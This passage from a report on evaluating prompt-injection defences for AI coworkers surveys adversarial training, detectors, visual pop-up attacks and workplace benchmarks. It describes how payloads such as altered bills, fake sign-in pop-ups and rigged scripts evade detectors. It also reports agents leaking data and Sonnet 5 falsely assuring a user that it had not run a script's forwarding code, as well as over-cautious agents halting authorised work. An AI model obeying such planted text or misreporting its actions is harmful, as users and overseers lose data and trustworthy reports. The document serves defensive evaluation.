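GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for the human participants. However, GPT-Red could practise on the target, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator, and it cut prices and cancelled another customer's order.

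The clearest improvement is against text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI's most impressive figure is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. Both results come from direct injections, so neither measures how well the models resist instructions hidden in a document such as an invoice.

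The results for indirect injection are also good, but less uniform:

- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the public contest, which were not part of the training, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for that contest, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. This was a static test, because the attacks dated from 2025.
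- Wallace and colleagues also held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some sets of tasks and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6's resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Errors in grading keep some of these scores below 100%, but probably don't explain all the failures.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or develop over several turns. In training it could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and never the files that hold the agent's privileged instructions. The training therefore didn't cover a malicious skill that the harness loads as trusted instructions. But the tests left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so an attacker might succeed less often against the complete system. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't reduce the model's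 general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

My main doubt is about the test design, because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the adaptive test attacks.

 The results therefore show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, and only an attacker developed separately can show how far that resistance extends.

### Instructions the agent has to follow

A model can score well on most injection tests by ignoring every instruction in a file or web page. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where that doesn't work. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from third-party content. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and the login may require a code that arrives by email. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to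 what it finds.

Li and colleagues combined the tasks with hostile goals to make 560 test cases, and put the payloads where a stranger could write, such as an advertising banner. They judged Meta SecAlign the most practical of the ten defences they tried. But attacks on it succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and it completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. Some of the drop in completed tasks may be because the tasks take twice as many steps on average as AgentDojo's. The attacks were static, and Li and colleagues call them relatively weak against the newest models, so an adaptive attacker would presumably do better.

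Dhouib and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness more directly, by comparing the same Gemma model before and after training. With no attack, the model completed 61.7% of AgentDyn's tasks before training with Meta SecAlign's method and 45.6% after. The researchers also describe a trained model that stopped halfway through an authorised password change to ask the user for the verification code, although it could have retrieved the code with its tools and had been told to finish without help. An agent that does this throughout its work isn't much use, though some companies might welcome a pause before a password change.

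They attribute this to training that constantly penalises the model for following planted instructions but gives it little practice at following legitimate ones from the same source. Their method, RAISED, is meant to correct this. The model first invents tasks that depend on helpful instructions in tool results, solves them and writes injections to plant in those results. A copy of the model then trains on the versions with injections, learning to predict the same next words as the original model did on the clean versions. The copy should therefore ignore the injection but still respond to everything else in the tool result.

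On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the attack success rate for Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 53.4% to 1.6%, and the model still completed 60.0% of the tasks.

Dhouib and colleagues claim robustness for RAISED only against static attacks. Meta SecAlign had a similar score on AgentDojo before Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively, so we can't tell from RAISED's 1.0% whether it would withstand adaptive attacks any better. RAISED's real advance is in preserving useful work. Dhouib and colleagues also say it shouldn't replace access controls, sandboxing or limits on what tools can do.

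### Questions to ask about a trained model

A vendor that says it trained its model to resist prompt injection could mean any of these methods. A reviewer can find out more by asking:

1. **Did anyone develop new attacks against the trained model, or only replay old ones?** The reviewer should also ask how many tries the attackers had and whether they saw the model's responses.
2. **Did the test attacks come from the system that produced the training attacks?** If so, the reviewer should ask for results from a different automated attacker or from outside testers.
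3. **What does the percentage count?** It should refer to indirect injection, and the vendor should say whether it counts attempts or scenarios.
4. **How much ordinary work does the model still complete?** The vendor should give this figure with and without attacks, and include tasks that depend on instructions in files. Without it, a low attack success rate may only mean that the agent has become too cautious to be useful.
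5. **Do the test tasks resemble the buyer's?** Chen and colleagues found that fixed attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases on AgentDojo but 52.6% on SEP, a benchmark of simpler text tasks.
6. **How does the harness label each source?** The answer should cover email, pasted text, saved memory, skills and tool descriptions, because training can't make up for a wrong label.

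## Judging filters and detectors

A detector runs alongside the model and, unlike training, doesn't require changing it, so it appeals to companies that buy their model from someone else.

### How a detector works and where it can sit

Most detectors for incoming text are small language models built only to detect attacks. Developers take a model of the BERT family, which analyses text but doesn't hold conversations, and train it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The model then scores each new passage, and if the score is above a chosen threshold, the harness withholds the whole document or cuts out the offending sentences. Some products instead use a full-sized language model to read the document and return a cleaned copy.

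A detector can sit at any of four points:

- On incoming content, it reads each email, web page or tool result before the agent's model does.
- On files, it scans a skill or document once, before the agent first uses it.
- On proposed actions, it compares what the model has asked to do with what the user wanted, before the harness does it.
- On the whole run, it reads the record of everything the agent has read and done. This gives it the most evidence, but some of the harm may already have happened.

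Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of hostile items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both. Recall alone is not enough to judge a detector, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

### Adaptive attacks on four detectors

Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors for incoming text: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, the academic model PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor, whose design is secret. Their search program generated new payloads and, after each try, received the detector's score and whether it had raised an alarm. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

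| Detector | Fixed payload | Adaptive search | Median tries before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary work but did little to stop the fixed payload. Combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

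People got hundreds of payloads past the detectors in the public contest. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard running, compared with 9.3% on the same task without it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the gap probably reflects who took part or how much they had practised. Still, these results give no evidence that PromptGuard protected the model.

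### Why PIGuard scored 71% in one test and 28% in another

Ma and colleagues also tested PIGuard with their low-budget attacker, AutoDojo. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, fixed payloads never got past PIGuard, but AutoDojo succeeded in 28.0% of cases, far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported.

The search program had up to 800 tries at each scenario and needed to succeed only once, whereas AutoDojo had six tries. AutoDojo's score comes from trying a single payload on several user requests, and is the share of those requests on which it worked.

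The tests also used different models. Without a detector, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, while AutoDojo succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 52.4% of cases. The two results look much more alike when measured by how much PIGuard cut the success rate, which was 29 percentage points in the first test and 24 in the second. With four other models behind PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in only 0.8% to 10.5% of cases.

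When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo access to PIGuard's scores, which the search program also had, its success rate fell to 23.4%, so this access is probably not the explanation. AutoDojo rewrote its payloads to get past the detector, and the new versions were less effective at steering the agent. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%.

Any attack success rate reported for PIGuard also depends on the model, attacker and scoring rule used in the test. A buyer who receives such a figure should ask for the result of the same test with the detector switched off.

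### Hostile text that looks like office text

One of AutoDojo's successful attacks gets past the PIGuard detector by looking like a bill. A user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed attack, the file contains a message that addresses the AI directly and tells it to make a different payment first. PIGuard removes nearly all of this message, and the attack fails. AutoDojo's version has an amount, a date and a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard passes it unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker.

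No sentence in that bill is suspicious by itself. Suppliers change banks, and they announce it this way. If an honest supplier and a thief send the same notice, a detector that reads only the notice must classify both the same way. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the supplier moved its account and whether the user meant the agent to accept such a change based on the bill alone. Training the detector on more hostile and harmless texts can't supply that information.

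The classifier in front of Microsoft's Copilot missed the EchoLeak email because the email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful payloads didn't look harmful or like clear attempts to override the user. They don't think a detector that sees such text out of context could flag it without many more false alarms.

The problem is worst when the user leaves decisions to the document, and people use AI coworkers largely to avoid spelling out every detail. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. With PIGuard protecting a GPT-4o mini agent, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had named the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, such as working through a to-do list. The second group had only 24 cases, so the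 exact figure is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared with the other detectors.

### Detectors that rely on a secret

Two designs avoid judging the text by its wording. They run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the document under inspection. If an instruction in the document distracts the model from repeating the word, DataSentinel flags the document. Nasr and colleagues tested it on two simple jobs, judging the sentiment of a text and spotting spam. The attacker had to make the model do one job when the user had asked for the other, without being flagged. A trained attacker got past DataSentinel every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text redefined the terms of the task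 rather than telling the model to abandon it.

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. An agent asked only to summarise invoices has no reason to send an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction presumably came from an invoice.

MELON's weakness is that an attacker can write text that takes effect only in the normal run. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search program found such text in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON, and in 95% when it had the paper and the code.

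Both detectors look for text that overrides whatever the model is doing at the time. Both attacks steered the model in other ways, without stealing the secret.

### False alarms

A detector that removes instructions also removes the ones the agent needs. Ma and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which every task depends on helpful instructions in third-party content. GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of the tasks with no attack and no detector, but only 1.7% with the detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36.7% to 1.7%.

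*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 300 hostile and 300 harmless cases from a benchmark for AI coworkers. Each harmless case is the same task as a hostile one, without the payload.

| Detector | What it reads | Hostile cases caught | Recall | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text | 40 | 13.3% | 31 | 10.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 55 | 18.3% | 21 | 7.0% |
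| AgentDoG | The whole run | 167 | 55.7% | 8 | 2.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Files | 159 | 53.0% | 33 | 11.0% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | Files | 270 | 90.0% | 90 | 30.0% |

The table isn't a fair ranking, because the detectors were given different evidence about the same cases. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 were at the greatest disadvantage, because they were given only text, and a case counts as hostile because of what the agent would do. Yao and colleagues tested only whether the detectors could tell hostile cases from the others, not whether they could stop an attack during a live run. The program that wrote the payloads optimised them against agents rather than these detectors, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would presumably do better.

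Half of the cases in this test were hostile. In a real office almost none are, and that changes what an alarm means. If *h* is the share of items that are hostile, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Suppose a company's agents handle a million items, 100 of them hostile. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner would catch 90 of the 100 and raise about 300,000 false alarms. AgentDoG would catch about 56 and raise about 27,000.

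In the test, 75% of the alarms from Cisco's scanner and 95% of those from AgentDoG were real. In the illustration, about one in 3,300 alarms from Cisco's scanner would be real, and one in 480 from AgentDoG. Checking AgentDoG's alarms would take 450 hours at a minute each. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

The real numbers could be better, because the harmless cases in the benchmark closely resemble the hostile ones and ordinary mail may be easier to recognise as harmless. They could also be worse, because the survey of the open web found injections on only about one page in 100,000, which would mean ten hostile items in the million instead of 100.

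The illustration is also unfair to Cisco's scanner, because nobody would run a skill scanner on a million items. At the same rate, a company that wants to approve 200 skills might get 60 false alarms, which one person could check in a few days. A high false positive rate is much easier to tolerate for files that someone reviews once than for every email.

### Stopping crude attacks and raising the cost

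Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Blocking these has some value, since most of the injections that researchers find on the web are crude copies of a few templates. PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's fixed payload on all five main models that Ma and colleagues tried.

But a buyer can't assume that every detector does even this. Against GPT-4o mini, the same fixed payload succeeded in 58.6% of cases without a detector and 54.2% with PromptGuard.

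Detectors also make attackers work harder. In the scenarios where the search program succeeded, it needed a median of 13 tries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against PIGuard. The extra 33 tries add little work for an attacker who has automated the search and practises on their own subscription. They matter more if the attacker has to practise on the victim's agent, because each blocked payload is then a warning to the victim.

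MELON can make a large difference against an attacker who has only one chance. When contest participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But the benefit depends on the model, and MELON did not help GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting (1.9% succeeded without it and 2.4% with it).

If the model already resists most attacks, a detector may reduce the agent's usefulness more than it improves security. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoDojo succeeded in 1.8% of cases without a detector and 0.8% with PIGuard. With no attack, PIGuard lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 70.2% to 47.4%.

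### AttriGuard's test of why the agent acts

If the text alone can't settle the matter, a detector could look at what caused the action. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, propose a test that compares the agent's next step with the step it would take if outside text could inform it but not direct it. They define the influence of outside text on a tool call as

control effect = log *p*(call, given the original text) − log *p*(call, given the text with its steering removed)

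where *p* is the probability that the model makes the call. A large value means that the outside text is driving the call. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the model again:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as emailing bank statements to a supplier.
2. Before the harness acts, a second model rewrites the outside text. It turns structured data into plain description and commands into reports, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. At the strictest setting, it also weakens claims that one step requires another.
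3. The agent's model receives the same history with the rewritten text and chooses its next step again.
4. If it makes the same call, the harness carries out the original one. If the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the call has disappeared, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to get on with the user's task.

The rewritten text is only for this check, so the agent still works from the original. When He and colleagues made the agent work from the rewritten text, it completed fewer tasks.

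AttriGuard stopped every attack in four sets of fixed payloads. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. Tasks took about three times as long.

Nasr and colleagues had used a search attack, which He and colleagues then adapted and ran on 61 cases, with 200 tries at each. The attacker knew how each defence worked. In this table, PromptArmor is the method that prompts an ordinary language model to remove injections, not the security firm of the same name.

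| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 82.0% | Not tested |
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Not tested | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |

With 500 tries on Gemini, the rate rose to 90.2% for MELON and 57.4% for PIGuard but stayed the same for AttriGuard. AttriGuard did much better than any of the older detectors, which suggests that examining causes is a sounder approach than classifying text.

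The exact figures deserve caution. The 6.6% is four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. AttriGuard's own developers ran the test. Their attacker may also have been weaker than the original from Nasr and colleagues, because it succeeded in only 24.6% of cases against Meta SecAlign, compared with 96% for the original.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard had the same goal of getting the agent to open a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, which made opening it look like a sensible part of the user's task. An agent doesn't need to be steered towards a goal that fits its task this well, so removing the steering doesn't change what it does.

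For the same reason, He and colleagues left out tasks in which the user lets outside text fully decide an action. The bill with the changed account would probably be one, because the user asked the agent to pay whatever the bill said. They also left out attacks that change only what the agent writes, because AttriGuard checks only tool calls. For example, it wouldn't stop the supplier from getting a flattering entry in the clerk's list. The two exclusions removed 62 of the 944 attack cases in the benchmark.

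### Agents that read screenshots

Some agents work from screenshots, as Claude Cowork does when it uses the computer. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defences for two kinds of these agents: computer-use agents, which receive only the screenshot, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the buttons and fields on the page.

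The attack is a pop-up on a copy of a real website. It might say that the user's session has expired and offer a button to sign in again. The button leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file, but its destination appears only in the page's code, so the notice is the only false thing in the screenshot. An attack succeeds if the agent types something into the attacker's sign-in form, grants a permission or requests the file before any alarm goes off.

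The adaptive attacker could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds. It succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, against ten defence set-ups for computer-use agents and eleven for browser-use agents. This result is weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems, because the original pop-ups already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs, respectively, with no defence. Most of the defences made almost no difference to the original pop-ups' success, and three of the detectors never flagged them.

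SnapGuard looks for suspicious visual patterns and phrases. On browser-use agents, it held the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate, but the adaptive attacker raised this to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders in the screenshots triggered. The detector was therefore mostly reacting to the layout, which an attacker can change.

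A guard called DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task. It did better than most on browser-use agents, where the adaptive attacker succeeded in 74.1% of runs, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. The other detectors raised none in those runs. Even if the runs were fully independent, though, zero alarms in 60 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 5%, or 50,000 alarms in a million harmless pages.

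The agent and the attacker ran on the same small open-weight model (8 billion parameters), so the success rates don't carry over to the much stronger models in commercial products. Without further changes, the pop-ups also succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on two other open-weight models.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one of the detectors, WARD, on their attack pages. None of the attacks then succeeded, though the team didn't report letting the attacker adapt to the retrained version. But WARD had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups in general. When the researchers replaced the hostile pop-ups with legitimate notices, it flagged 39% of them for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents, up from about 1% before retraining.

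## Testing in a realistic workplace

Many of the tests described so far, including Google DeepMind's swarm test, put the payload where the agent was almost certain to read it. In an office, though, the clerk's agent may have hundreds of files available and open only a few of them during a fifty-step task. Colleagues can also write to the shared folders, including some who shouldn't see everything the clerk can see. Several benchmarks published in 2026 include some of these conditions.

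### A hostile colleague among hundreds of files

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, starts from 15 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers wrote for an earlier test of professional work. In one, the AI has to work out how a delay in capital spending would change a company's cash position. Each task comes with a simulated workplace of 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar, and a run averages about 57 turns.

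The attacker is a colleague or collaborator who can add files to shared folders but can't open the victim's protected files or use the victim's accounts. The attacker therefore has to trick the agent into doing things like forwarding an email containing a one-time passcode or copying a confidential valuation to a folder the attacker can read. In half of the cases the attacker knows three or four keywords from the task, such as the client's name, which people pick up in conversation, and in the rest the attacker knows none.

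Yang and colleagues built 180 attacked cases from the 15 tasks and ran 12 models on all of them. In 120 cases, the attacker plants text for the agent to find, either a request in a document or message, or a note telling it to run a script. In half of these, a background program plants the text while the agent is working. In the remaining 60 of the 180 cases, the user asks the agent to run a script, not knowing that the attacker controls it.

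### Exposure rate

The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the agent reads the payload at all. Yang and colleagues count a run as exposed if any tool result contains the planted instruction, whether or not the agent then follows it. Seeing only the file's name doesn't count. For planted attacks, roughly,

attack success rate = exposure rate × success rate among exposed runs

How often a model reads the payload needs to be separated from how often the attack then works, because the same overall success rate can hide differences in both. The planted attacks succeeded in 16 of 120 cases (13%) against each of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini read the payload in 89% of its runs and Luna in only 33%. Once the model had read the payload, the attack worked about 15% of the time on Gemini and 41% on Luna. These rates are approximate because an agent occasionally runs a planted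 script without reading the note that recommends it. Luna also scored less than half as well as Gemini on the tasks themselves, so it may have missed many payloads because it did less of the work.

Yang and colleagues treat a low exposure rate as a sign of robustness. A low rate does protect the user in that workplace, but it isn't reliable because the attacker can influence it. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra read the payload in 85% of runs when it was in a new file whose name suited the task. When the attacker added the payload to an existing file, the rate was 20% or 45%, depending on where in the file it went. The lower rates are surprising because the attacker who edited the existing file knew the user's whole request and had watched the agent open that file on an earlier run. A reviewer who checks who can edit important documents should therefore also check who can add new files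 beside them.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and harness in *AgentS4D*. Of all their runs, 68.0% were unsafe, rising to 75.8% when they excluded inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the payload. The first figure measures how often the attacks worked in that test's offices, while the second is closer to a measure of how well the agents resisted what they read. A vendor that reports a low attack success rate from a workplace test should also report how often its agents encountered the payload.

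### Planted text and requested scripts

The table gives APEX-Harm's results for six of the 12 models. The two middle success columns combine categories that Yang and colleagues report separately.

| Model | Exposure rate, planted attacks | Success, planted attacks (120) | Success, requested scripts (60) | Success, all cases (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
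| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 0% | 85% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 13% | 73% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33% | 13% | 98% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 33% | 73% | 47% |

The average in the last column depends heavily on the decision to make a third of the cases script attacks. Opus 5 has the best average, but Sonnet 5 and Astra did better on planted attacks, with no failures. A firm whose staff never ask the agent to run a shared script would care mostly about planted attacks, and the top three rank differently on those.

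Astra had the most lopsided results. Planted attacks never succeeded in any category, while script attacks succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time across the three script categories. The 0% is good evidence, but Astra read the payload in only 59 of the 120 cases, which weakens it. If those 59 runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. They all come from the same 15 tasks, so the true rate could be higher. The attackers also didn't adapt their payloads after a failure.

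The comparison between companies isn't quite fair either. Yang and colleagues ran Astra at its low reasoning setting and both Claude models at their maximum. With more reasoning, Astra might have inspected the scripts more carefully, but it might also have read more files, and so more payloads.

### Whether a malicious script counts as prompt injection

In 15 of the 60 script cases, the script does its damage as soon as it runs, and Astra failed all 15. These cases are hard to call prompt injection, because the instruction to run the script came from the user, who was entitled to give it, and ordinary code caused the damage. A human analyst who ran the same file would have caused the same leak. A model could still fail these cases even if it ignored every instruction in other people's text.

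The other 45 cases are closer to injection. The script stops with an error message naming a required input, such as the identifier of the email with the passcode, and the agent finds it. The error message is third-party text, and the agent searches the user's mailbox because of it, although the user asked only for a calculation. In one run, Sonnet 5 handed over the identifier and later described this in its to-do list as authentication to unlock the task. These attacks succeeded against Astra in 36 of the 45 cases.

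The distinction matters mainly because the two kinds of attack need different defences. Training a model to distrust planted text does little to protect against a program the user has vouched for. The safety of such a program depends on who can replace it, whether anyone inspects it and what it can access when it runs. A buyer still has reason to count both kinds, because AI coworkers routinely run code and the skills people install for them often include scripts.

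Inspection can work. In every comparison that Yang and colleagues made, scripts in readable source code had the lowest success rate or tied for it, and compiled programs, which are much harder to read, usually did better for the attacker. However, the agent has to inspect the program before running it:

- Astra tried to read a compiled program as text, got an error and ran it anyway.
- Opus 5 ran a program and took it apart in the same step, so its warning came after the program had downloaded and executed the attacker's code.
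- Sonnet 5 ran a script and read its source only later. It then told the user that it had not executed the part that forwards emails, although the script had already forwarded one.

The user in the last example would have received a clear warning about the script, along with a false assurance that nothing had happened. An agent's own account of a run is therefore not enough to show that the run was safe.

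### Leaks to a colleague

Some of the planted requests were for the agent to send information outside the company by email, chat or a web link. Others were for it to put the information in a shared folder or calendar entry, where a colleague without permission could read it. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of request on three models, with 28 external and 32 internal cases per model.

| Model | Success, outside leak | Success, internal leak |
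|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4% | 91% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 46% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 59% |

DeepSeek refused to email the user's request to an outside address, calling this an exfiltration risk in its written reasoning. But it followed a planted note's instruction to save the client's confidential code in the shared folder, reasoning that creating a file was benign and "There's no exfiltration".

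The difference is large, but the exact rates should be read with caution. These models leaked more often in this comparison than in the main results, so rates from one shouldn't be applied to the other. The requests also weren't matched, and some of the internal ones asked for facts that seemed fairly harmless, such as the client's country. The test also put secrets such as a project passphrase in the user's own request, which few real users would do.

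Other work finds similar problems even without an attacker. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for company agents, found that models understand broad organisational boundaries but struggle to judge particular flows of information. In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. Sending the full list to the user's family would have been fine. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who receives it, so it isn't enough to check whether the information is secret or the address is outside the company.

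This matters most in firms that must keep some employees from seeing each other's work, such as a bank advising on two competing deals or a law firm acting for clients with opposing interests. Restricting the mail tool to company addresses doesn't stop leaks between colleagues. The inventory of ways the agent can leak data needs to list every shared folder, channel and calendar it can write to, and who can read each one.

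### Good work from an unsafe run

In APEX-Harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash did the best professional work of the 12 models, with an average score of 0.877 out of 1, but attacks on it succeeded in a third of its runs. The same run can produce a correct spreadsheet and leak data, and a user who sees only the spreadsheet will naturally assume that the run went well.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Of their 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, and the agent still finished the user's task in 97% of those. It finished the task in about 86% of the other runs, a lower rate partly because some of them broke down for technical reasons. Checking the deliverable would have caught almost none of the unsafe behaviour. A few of the completion checks required little more than a readable file, but an office worker in a hurry may not check much more than that.

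A warning from the agent isn't reliable protection either. In *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the model MiniMax M3, running on OpenClaw, identified a concrete security risk in 97.9% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 31.2%. So in at least 29% of runs, the model pointed out a danger and the attack still succeeded. A reviewer has to check what changed in the mailbox, the folders and the network records.

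### Changing the model or the harness

A buyer usually chooses a finished product, so it helps to know how much of its safety comes from the model and how much from the harness. Yao and colleagues, whose detector comparison was discussed earlier, tested both in August 2026 with their benchmark ACTBENCH. They ran the 300 hostile cases three times for each combination of model and harness.

All 15 models ran in the OpenClaw harness, and the attack success rate ranged from 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the same tasks without a payload, every model met between 87% and 94% of the requirements, so the safer models weren't simply doing less.

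Yao and colleagues then kept DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model and tested it in six harnesses. The rate ranged from 73.7% on QwenPaw to 94.4% on OpenClaw. They conclude that safety varies more with the model than with the harness.

These high rates partly reflect how the team chose the cases. It put payloads only where the agent had looked during a run without an attack, so the agent was likely to see them. It also kept a case only if the payload had worked in every trial run during construction. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary hostile document would succeed, though the differences between models on the same cases are still informative.

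The conclusion about harnesses is less certain because it rests on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which almost any attack could fool. When attacks succeed nearly every time, the harness can make little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro had also written the candidate payloads, and may have been unusually susceptible to them. Bai and colleagues tested several models on three harnesses and found that the harness mattered much more for GLM-5.2, with attacks succeeding 12.6% of the time on Nanobot, 23.8% on Hermes and 54.7% on OpenClaw.

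The benchmarks also disagree on which harness is safest. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw was the worst of six harnesses in ACTBENCH but the best of four in AgentS4D, when judged on runs in which the agent had met the payload or explicitly defended against it. Three of the harnesses appeared in both tests. Even the same combination of model and harness can get very different scores. GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw scored 37.8% in ACTBENCH and 75.6% in HarnessRisk, though the OpenClaw versions, cases and scoring rules differed.

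One reason may be that the harness affects some attacks much more than others. Yao and colleagues score each attack from 0 to 1 by how many of its conditions it met. For attacks that poison the agent's memory, the average score ranged from 0.24 to 0.98 across the six harnesses. For attacks that trick the agent into calling the wrong tool, it was at least 0.91 on all of them. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated test of five harnesses, also found that harnesses designed for security could still be highly vulnerable to specific risks. A test that left out those risks would make such a harness look much safer than it is.

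A buyer therefore needs test results for the specific model and harness being sold, preferably on attacks that matter to the buyer's work. If the vendor replaces either one, the old results may no longer apply.

### Running the same case again

Because a model's responses vary, an agent that passes a test once may fail the same test later. This matters for a planted document, which can stay in a folder for weeks while the agent reads it repeatedly.

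ACTBENCH's three runs per case show how much repetition adds. Attacks on Qwen3.7-max succeeded in 37.7% of cases on the first run. By the second run they had succeeded at least once in 48.3% of cases, and by the third in 54.7%. If every case had the same 37.7% chance on each independent run, the share after three runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.377)³ ≈ 76%

The actual figure is 21 percentage points lower because the cases aren't equally difficult. In some, the attack succeeds almost every time, so repeating it adds little to the count. In others, it almost never succeeds. A simple mixture reproduces all three published figures if the attack always succeeds in 20% of cases, never succeeds in 36%, and succeeds about 40% of the time in the remaining 44%.

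In that mixture, the share of cases that fail at least once levels off at 64%, however many times the attacker tries. But three runs can't show whether the other 36% are really safe or just unlikely to fail. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, adapts a method that uses a Beta distribution to spread the chances of failure smoothly between 0 and 1. Such a curve fits Qwen's three figures almost as well as the mixture does, but it predicts that about 84% of the cases, rather than 64%, would fail at least once in 100 runs.

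All of this is about repeating one unchanged payload. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve.

APEX-Harm ran each case only once. Its averages may still be fairly steady. When *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks through agents' skills, ran 60 of its cases three times on one set-up, the overall success rate changed little. But in a single case, a few runs can easily miss an attack that only sometimes works. If a hostile invoice has a 10% chance of getting the clerk's agent to send out bank statements, the attack will fail in all three of three independent test runs about 73% of the time. It would take 29 such runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

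## Reading the robustness figures that AI companies publish

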